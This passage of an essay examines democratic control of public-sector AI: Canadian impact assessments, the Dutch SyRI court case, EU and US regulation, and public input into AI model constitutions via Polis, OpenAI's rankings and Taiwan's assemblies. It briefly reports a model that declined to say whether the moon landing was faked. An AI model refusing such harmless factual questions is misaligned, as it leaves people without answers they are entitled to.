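| I | 0–25% | None | Software | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Software | No special approval |
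| III | 51–75% | At least one | Only a person | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | Only a person | The Treasury Board |

Suppose the permit office were Canadian and its system scored 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. That would put the system at level III, where a person must make every final decision. If the office also had 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk (80.5%), the risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. The system would then be at level II and could refuse applicants by itself. With 61 points, the office would get no deduction and the system would stay at level III.

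The points for reducing risk come from sensible measures, such as consulting people, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. But none of these is a substitute for a person who can listen to an applicant, so it seems odd that they can remove the need for one. It is even odder that a department has to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, a department that never looked for a problem can therefore be rated safer than one that looked and found it.

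The assessment's main strength is that officials must state in writing why they want to automate the decision and whether they need new legal authority. They must also consult the department's lawyers from the start. Officials planning something like Robodebt could still have given a false answer about the law, but the answer would have been public, and opponents could have checked it years before a royal commission obtained the cabinet papers.

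But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells the department that commissions a review to select the reviewers too, and the directive lets it choose a contractor. A reviewer who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. It is also unclear whether every system that needs an assessment has one. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a list of 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools probably didn't need one because they made no decisions about individuals, but outsiders had no easy way to tell which tools did need one.

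### What the contract has to secure

An agency that buys its software can usually inspect only what the contract allows. The Canadian directive therefore requires suppliers of proprietary software to hand over every released version, which the department keeps. The government also retains the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outsiders to do so.

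These terms suit a program that runs on the department's own computers, but they suit a large language model less well, because the company usually runs the model on its own servers and is unlikely to give every customer a copy. An agency using such a model can test it from outside and record what it does. But if the company retires the model, the agency may no longer be able to reconstruct an old decision unless it has negotiated continued access.

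Contracts also let governments change how a model behaves without passing a law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Congress did not vote on these principles, and a president can use government contracts to pursue his own wishes as easily as the public's.

### Registers and auditors

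A register lists the systems a government uses, so that journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians know what to ask about. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up early registers, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that many of their entries lacked even basic figures on accuracy or fairness. Registers also tend to be incomplete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations were using or testing 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the national register.

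The AI Act will require an EU-wide database of high-risk systems. Developers who conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it, though the EU reduced the information they must give when it amended the act in July 2026. But systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The permit office's score would therefore be in the database, but applicants and voters couldn't look it up.

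Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that a government may have to keep some details of a surveillance system secret for a time, but not that it may have to hide the system's existence. Foreign intelligence services are more likely to discover a hidden system than the country's own citizens are, and citizens can't debate a system they don't know exists.

Public auditors can inspect such systems. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. That is probably the best evidence that public audits of such systems are feasible and worth the money. But the auditors could only report their findings, leaving ministers to act on them and parliament to press the ministers.

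### The court that stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It let public bodies combine 17 categories of data about the residents of an area. A risk model assigned points for certain patterns, and analysts examined the people who scored above a threshold. They could then file a "risk report", which stayed on a register for up to two years. Police and prosecutors could ask to see it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person that a report had been filed.

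Several civil society groups sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

1. A risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even if no penalty follows.
2. The state may interfere with private life for a good enough reason, and fighting fraud is one. Nobody disputed that the losses ran to hundreds of millions of euros. The state didn't have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.
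3. The interference must still strike a fair balance, with safeguards against abuse. The state had kept the risk model secret, so people could hardly defend themselves against a report, and the court couldn't check how the model worked.
4. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts". It might have linked poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, and nobody outside could verify that it hadn't.
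5. No independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each participating agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and the group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.
6. The legislation therefore did not strike a fair balance, and the articles that governed SyRI had no binding effect.

The third step matters most for other systems. The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning program. It refused to disclose the model, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour, and the court replied that it couldn't assess the claim. The secrecy counted against the government, whereas under Robodebt and in the childcare benefits affair, citizens suffered when they couldn't produce evidence.

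The case also shows how hard it is to get such a ruling. Two individuals had joined the suit, but the court rejected their claims because they couldn't show that SyRI had processed their data. This is difficult to show when nobody has to tell the people affected. Only the organisations could go ahead, and they won more than five years after SyRI's rules were adopted. The court awarded them €3,250.51 in costs but refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

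The court also did not object to the policy behind SyRI. It held that searching only poor districts for fraud was not necessarily disproportionate, and it left in place a broader article that lets agencies share data. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics called "Super SyRI". This roughly fits the Knight Institute's distinction between rights and policy. A court can rule that a system lacks safeguards, but it is up to voters and legislators to decide whether the state should search poor districts harder than rich ones.

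### European regulators

The AI Act was supposed to provide many of the safeguards that SyRI lacked. Public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and national authorities will be able to demand documents and order a system off the market. But most of these rules have been postponed to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

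The European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. National authorities were not ready, and neither were the technical standards that tell developers how to comply. The second reason raises a democratic concern because these standards are written in private organisations by committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Bogiatzis-Gibbons objects that this leaves political choices about values to people nobody elected. The delay shows that these organisations can also hold up a law passed by an elected parliament when they finish the standards late.

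Supervision will be divided between the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. It can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and have a system withdrawn or recalled. A benefits agency that uses one of these systems still answers to a national authority, and each country can decide whether its public bodies have to pay fines.

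European enforcement has gone further under the Digital Services Act. This law requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

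| Company | Case opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 |

X's fine, the first under the law, was for misleading blue checkmarks and a lack of transparency, including an advertising archive that researchers couldn't use properly, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The two shopping sites were fined for failing to deal with the risk of illegal goods. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, points out that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping. It had not examined the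 risks of its own service, such as whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. Temu's fine is a useful precedent because it means a company can't satisfy the law with a risk assessment that would fit any of its competitors.

The procedure is slow, though, and a platform can rewrite its ranking formula many times in the meantime. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) came more than two and a half years after the case opened, and Meta can still reply before any decision. A fine doesn't change the software straight away either. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had three months to propose a plan, a board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide and set a deadline.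 Further penalties become likely only after that.

None of these three fines was for a feed's effect on political opinion. The Commission has come closer in its preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Sarah K reports that these findings target endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. In January 2026 the Commission also widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommendation software. But proving that a ranking formula has made voters more conservative is much harder than proving that a shop sells unsafe toys. The experiment on X needed thousands of volunteers to detect a small effect, and a regulator would also have to say how large an effect is too large.

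### Washington and the states

A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires American federal agencies to test a high-impact system and assess its effects before using it. They then have to monitor the system, train staff and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any system that didn't meet these conditions by April 2026.

As written, this is stricter than anything in the Canadian directive, but the agency's own chief AI officer can waive the conditions. The 2025 inventory, which agencies compiled before the deadline, was missing much of the information on safeguards. A president can also replace the memorandum at any time, as Trump replaced Biden's.

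The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can audit agencies, and each large agency has an inspector general who investigates it from within. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so an inspector who criticises a system the White House likes may risk dismissal.

Congress has passed no general law on AI, and many states have written their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for several years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The order can't override a state law, since that takes Congress or a court, and states have continued to legislate. Tennessee, for example, enacted a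 law against legal personhood for AI in April 2026.

The administration argues that companies can't comply with fifty sets of rules. This argument has some merit for a chatbot that people use in every state, but much less for a state's own welfare office. Trump's order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on how state governments buy and use AI, so a state can probably control its own benefits software. The federal government is more likely to override state rules on private systems that affect residents, such as rent software.

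### Weak and strong democratic control

Most of the powers described so far belong to the same executive that uses the software. In 2024, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposed a remedy with a weak and a strong form.

*Weak* control covers only what governments do with AI. It requires that citizens know which systems the government uses and what for, that laws passed by elected representatives authorise those systems, and that a body independent of the executive supervises them. The cases show why all three are needed. A law authorised SyRI, but the public couldn't see how it worked and no independent body reviewed its projects. Canada publishes its assessments, but a cabinet committee writes the rules and approves the riskiest systems.

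The third condition comes from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary and political thinker, who wanted a separate "control" branch of government that could audit officials, censure them and order corrections. He thought legislatures would overuse these powers against a president from another party and neglect them against one of their own. For AI, such a branch could restrict a system, order changes or stop it. Where a new branch of government isn't realistic, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an agency whose board members are appointed by the legislature and can be dismissed only for good cause.

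Even if a body of this kind is independent of the executive, it can't work if another branch leaves its seats empty. Taiwan's Control Yuan had no members from 2005 to 2008 because the opposition majority in the legislature refused to confirm the president's nominees.

An industry can also capture the independent body that oversees it. The body would need people who understand the systems, and many of them have worked for the suppliers or hope to. Bogiatzis-Gibbons recommends competing experts for similar reasons. Publishing the body's findings would also help, because outsiders could see when it had been too lenient. The body would cost money, but perhaps not much compared with the billions of euros the Dutch state has spent on repairing the childcare benefits affair. An auditor who had noticed the nationality field in 2013 could have saved much of that.

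*Strong* control extends to private systems and gives a say to the people they affect. Its central power is to decide what AI may be used for, which includes keeping it out of an area altogether. The public might decide, for example, that no software should score families for child protection, however accurate it was. In an Amazon warehouse, a national rule might limit the tracking of workers, and the workers' representatives would supervise how managers used the technology on site. The public wouldn't choose training data or accuracy measures. (Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give much of this work to citizens' assemblies.)

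One objection is that this would stifle innovation. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that societies already limit other technologies and that the public could still choose to accept risks. That is true, but the harm from banning AI in a whole area is easy to miss, because nobody can identify the people whom better software would have helped. In the earlier example, excluding AI from hospital budgets would lead to 400 more deaths a year. The case for exclusion seems strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, as when an agency wrongly takes a child from its parents and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

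A legislature can already do most of this by passing a law. The strong form mainly adds the expectation that someone will ask whether AI belongs in an area before agencies and companies have built their work around it.

### Could the agency work without it?

The power to stop a system is of little use if nobody can take over the system's work. SyRI was easy to stop because no one's income depended on it. When the risk reports ended, benefits continued and inspectors went back to choosing cases in other ways. Stopping software that calculates benefits or allocates hospital budgets could leave people without income or hospitals without funds unless staff or another system took over.

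Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a month with software, and an official would need 20 minutes for each. Making them all by hand would take about 33,300 hours, or 256 officials working 130 hours a month. If the agency has kept only 30 caseworkers, they could handle 11,700 decisions, about 12%. A judge who found the software unlawful would have to choose between letting it run and leaving most claimants without an answer, and would probably give the agency a year or two to fix it.

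Shutting down a system may not restore the expertise that staff had before it was introduced. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons, citing Virginia Eubanks, notes that social work there remained automated and less skilled.

Suppliers can create the same dependence. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. A welfare office with fewer engineers and less money might need longer. A second supplier would help if one company failed or raised its prices, but not if a court objected to automating the decision at all.

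The Canadian directive requires continuity plans for when some systems are unavailable. Such plans usually cover breakdowns lasting hours or days, but a court order might keep a system switched off for years. An agency could prepare for that by switching the software off in one office for a week each year and recording how many claims staff completed and how many they got wrong. It could also agree on a simpler fallback in advance, such as continuing everyone's existing payments while officials deal with new claims first. This would cause some overpayments, and the agency would have to decide beforehand not to pursue people for them.

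## Can citizens choose what such systems aim at?

Decision-making software reflects many choices about who will be harmed by mistakes, such as how many innocent people an agency may investigate to catch one cheat. Legislators can make those choices for a benefit formula or a permit score. But they have mostly let companies decide how a chatbot should answer a question about immigration, or when an AI agent should refuse its user's order. The companies write these decisions down in their own documents, and since 2023 some have asked members of the public what the documents should contain.

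### A constitution by a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, which in 2023 was a list of principles. During training, a model judged which of two answers better fit a principle and learned to give answers like that one. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit, let the public write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

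1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
2. The participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
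4. They kept the statements with the most agreement across opinion groups until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained.
5. They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, and did about as well at language and maths. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

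The experiment didn't commit Anthropic to anything. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### How Polis finds agreement across groups

Polis first sorts participants into groups, because if it only counted votes, a large group could outvote a small one on every statement. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. In the Anthropic experiment there were two clusters, one nearly twice as large as the other.

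For each group, Polis then estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

$$p = \frac{\text{agreeing votes} + 1}{\text{votes} + 2}$$

The statement's score is the product of these estimates across all groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from being treated as certainty. For example, if only one member of a group has voted on a statement and that member agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

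Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 50 people, and everyone votes on both statements.

| | Group of 100 | Group of 50 | Total in favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80 agree: 81/102 = 0.79 | 30 agree: 31/52 = 0.60 | 110 | 0.47 |
| Statement B | 100 agree: 101/102 = 0.99 | 12 agree: 13/52 = 0.25 | 112 | 0.25 |

Statement B has more supporters but scores only about half as much, because most of the smaller group doesn't support it.

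Neither statement would have made it into the public constitution, where the cut-off score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The method therefore picks principles that hardly anyone objects to and drops the questions that divide people, which are often the ones that most need a political decision.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right, since the smaller group in the example can block a statement that three-quarters of all participants support. But the objection holds for minorities that Polis fails to detect. If 5% of each group have a disability and reject a principle that everyone else accepts, the score is still about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the principle is included.

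### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, but wasn't asked to write principles. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

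Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is less reassuring than it sounds because random rankings would reach 50% if the figure counts pairs of answers. The ranking model had also been trained on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may have matched participants' partly because that training taught it to favor what people like.

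The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, reports that OpenAI did not adopt some things participants supported, including tailored political content and erotica. The company had reason to be cautious about tailored political content, because someone who judges one message at a time can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them, each written for its reader.

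Nobody asked participants afterwards whether the amendments matched what they had meant. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and that developers and users direct the models within them.

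### Taiwan's assemblies

Taiwan has connected public deliberation more closely to law. Its vTaiwan platform uses machine learning to find agreement among thousands of comments on a proposed policy, and Sorota credits it with helping to settle disputes over ride-sharing.

In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on keeping online information trustworthy. Fraudsters were using AI-made videos of famous people in advertisements. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They discussed proposals in small video groups with an automated moderator. Most wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires such checks and can make platforms liable for victims' losses.

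The assembly's conclusions did not bind the ministry or the legislature, and the legislature might have passed a similar law anyway because fraud was already a major public concern. Participants also chose rules for companies rather than aims for a model. But a law followed within months, and platforms have to obey it. In the same year, a panel of 60 randomly chosen Belgians drew up non-binding recommendations on AI for the European Union.

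### Letting AI help people deliberate

Citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, and most people never get to sit in one. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the first model revises it. British participants preferred the resulting statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that the study did not account for differences between parts of the population, so the statements may have suited some kinds of people better than others.

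The Habermas Machine still needs people to take part themselves, but *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 746 Americans, who helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each person tried three methods and rated each out of 10.

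| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person argues with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then argues for them | 6.9 |
| One model interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants considered it about as fair to be represented by an agent as to speak for themselves, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." None of the methods involved discussion with other people. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer such discussion to sending an agent.

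Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents that represented invented people. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched what each person wanted. An agent had more influence if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. A citizen who knew this, or could pay for a better model, would therefore have more say than a neighbour. Organisers could limit the length of messages and give everyone the same model, but then one company's product would represent every citizen.

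Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions, where they drafted rules in words instead of dividing money, they always reached agreement by the first opportunity to end the discussion. People with real differences would probably have kept arguing. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which compares simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll, warns that a simulation can misrepresent the public's opinions even if it has the right mix of ages and incomes.

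### What a summary leaves out

Governments can also use AI simply to read what people send them. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies digital government, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that this poses a difficulty because every automated summary determines what officials see and what they miss.

Say a town receives 10,000 comments about a planned data centre. Most are about electricity bills, noise and jobs, but 12 come from households whose wells have begun to run dry. A summary of the five main themes could easily leave out the wells, although the council might consider them the most important issue raised. Spot checks wouldn't help much, because an official who compared the summary with 200 random comments would have a 78% chance of seeing none of the 12.

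Human clerks leave things out too, and few towns could pay them to read 10,000 comments carefully. Noveck wants governments to use AI for this work, but under stricter standards. Summaries should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace each point back to the original comments, the people represented should be able to contest the summary, and the results should inform a real decision. The right to contest would help most with the wells. If the software showed all senders how it had classified their comments, the 12 households could complain that it had filed theirs under "water bills".

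Moderators in the Anthropic experiment similarly removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot they were training had no way to report anything. An agent like Luna, with email and a phone line, could do so today. Participants never got to vote on whether it should, which is now a serious question.

### Votes that bind

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings that AI runs in, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

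The main advantage of a vote over a consultation is that when a ballot measure changes local law, a company can't review the result internally and adopt only the parts it likes. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues that democracy is a process of collective decision, so a machine that correctly identified everyone's judgements would still not give people a decision to make.

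But these votes had little to do with what AI systems aim at. A town can block a data center, but it has no say over the models that would have run there, and the company can run them somewhere else. The results also don't show whether voters feared higher bills or superintelligence. Unlike these voters, OpenAI's participants could explain in detail what they disliked about an answer, but they had no power to change it.

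Ireland used both a citizens' assembly and a referendum to decide on its abortion ban. The assembly's 99 randomly chosen citizens spent months hearing evidence and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament then put the question to a referendum in 2018, and voters removed the ban. A country could use the same procedure to decide questions such as whether software may score families for child protection. The assembly would have time to work out a sensible question, and the whole electorate would make the decision. This would be too slow and expensive for every paragraph of a Model Spec, but it could work for a few large questions.

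### When a company ignores the answer

Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. In its announcement, the company mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no public consultation. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the new document doesn't refer to the 2023 experiment, although Anthropic had shown that public input was feasible. He admires the document's openness about Anthropic's intentions but argues that openness isn't democratic authorisation. He also notes that the document doesn't cover all of Anthropic's specialised models, and that those supplied to the military may follow other rules.

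The two 2023 constitutions shared half of their ideas, and Abiri describes the other half as "50% divergence". That term probably overstates the conflict, because a principle can appear in only one list without contradicting anything in the other. Under the 2026 constitution, Claude should also be even-handed on political questions, which is close to what the participants wanted, though they had no way to require it.

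Anthropic has continued to ask people for their views. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic (2026) also published a survey of 51,993 Americans, in which only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 71% wanted the government involved. These results don't oblige the company to act either. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that companies can co-opt public participation for their own ends, and a company that often consults people without promising to act on their views is open to that suspicion.

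A company could promise, before it knows the results, to adopt any principle that scores above a published cut-off unless it publicly gives a specific reason for refusing, which an outside body would judge. This would still let it refuse a popular but dangerous principle. A legislature could require this commitment by law, or a government could buy models only from companies that make it. Abiri would go further and have the public write the principles under the authority of public institutions.

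A binding process would also need to settle which public's decisions bind the company. If Americans voted on how Claude should discuss religion, users in Kenya would be subject to another country's choice. The obvious solution is for each country to set rules for the models people use there, within limits that protect minorities. This would work better in democracies than in dictatorships, where the government could use the same power to silence its critics.

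### Whom a thousand people can speak for

A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a whole country's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but if 50 of them belong to a religious minority, the margin of error for that minority is about 14 points. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's sample lived in the United States, which left an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other 18 countries.

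The larger problem is that some people never had a chance to take part. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Anthropic's had to know something about generative AI already. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have to deal with one at a benefits office, and might care more than most about getting clear answers and being able to reach a person. Recruiting more participants in the same way wouldn't fix this.

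Assemblies such as Taiwan's partly avoid the problem by inviting people at random, though the people who accept may still be unrepresentative. Organisers can pay participants, translate the material and include more people from small groups. With 300 members of the religious minority instead of 50, the margin of error for that group would fall to about 6 points. Organisers can also publish the results for each group instead of a single average. A small panel doesn't need to represent the country if it only drafts a proposal that everybody then votes on, as in Ireland.

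### Preferences that AI helped to form

Even a perfect sample can only show what people want now, which AI may already have influenced. The Knight Institute's essay on regulating AI warns that such systems can shape people so deeply that it becomes incoherent to ask what the public prefers. A milder effect is quite plausible, since seven weeks of an algorithmic feed changed some political opinions in the experiment on X. Someone who has used the same chatbot for years might rank its style of answer highest because it is familiar. The model that helps people deliberate could influence them too. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, Google's Gemini wrote the draft budgets for AI safety. That is harmless in an experiment, but in a real consultation an AI company's product would be helping to write policy for the company's own industry.

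Outside influences always shape people's preferences, and elections go ahead even though television affects how voters think. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* argues that people form preferences in the process of governing, so a consultation can't discover a set of wishes that nothing has influenced. The influence is most worrying when whoever runs the consultation also controls what shaped the participants' preferences. An independent body could therefore run it, use models from several companies, and let participants hear from critics as well as from the industry.

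Some evidence suggests that using AI doesn't make people want less control over it. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved, about the same share as the public overall. Since these users were also younger, more educated and more often male, the comparison can't isolate the effect of using AI.

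A better test would borrow the design of the X experiment. Researchers could recruit people who don't use AI, give a random half of them free access to it for six months, and then ask everyone what a model should refuse to do. Comparing the two groups' answers would help the researchers estimate how much using AI had changed people's views, but not which answers were wiser. They would need to run the test while enough people still don't use AI.
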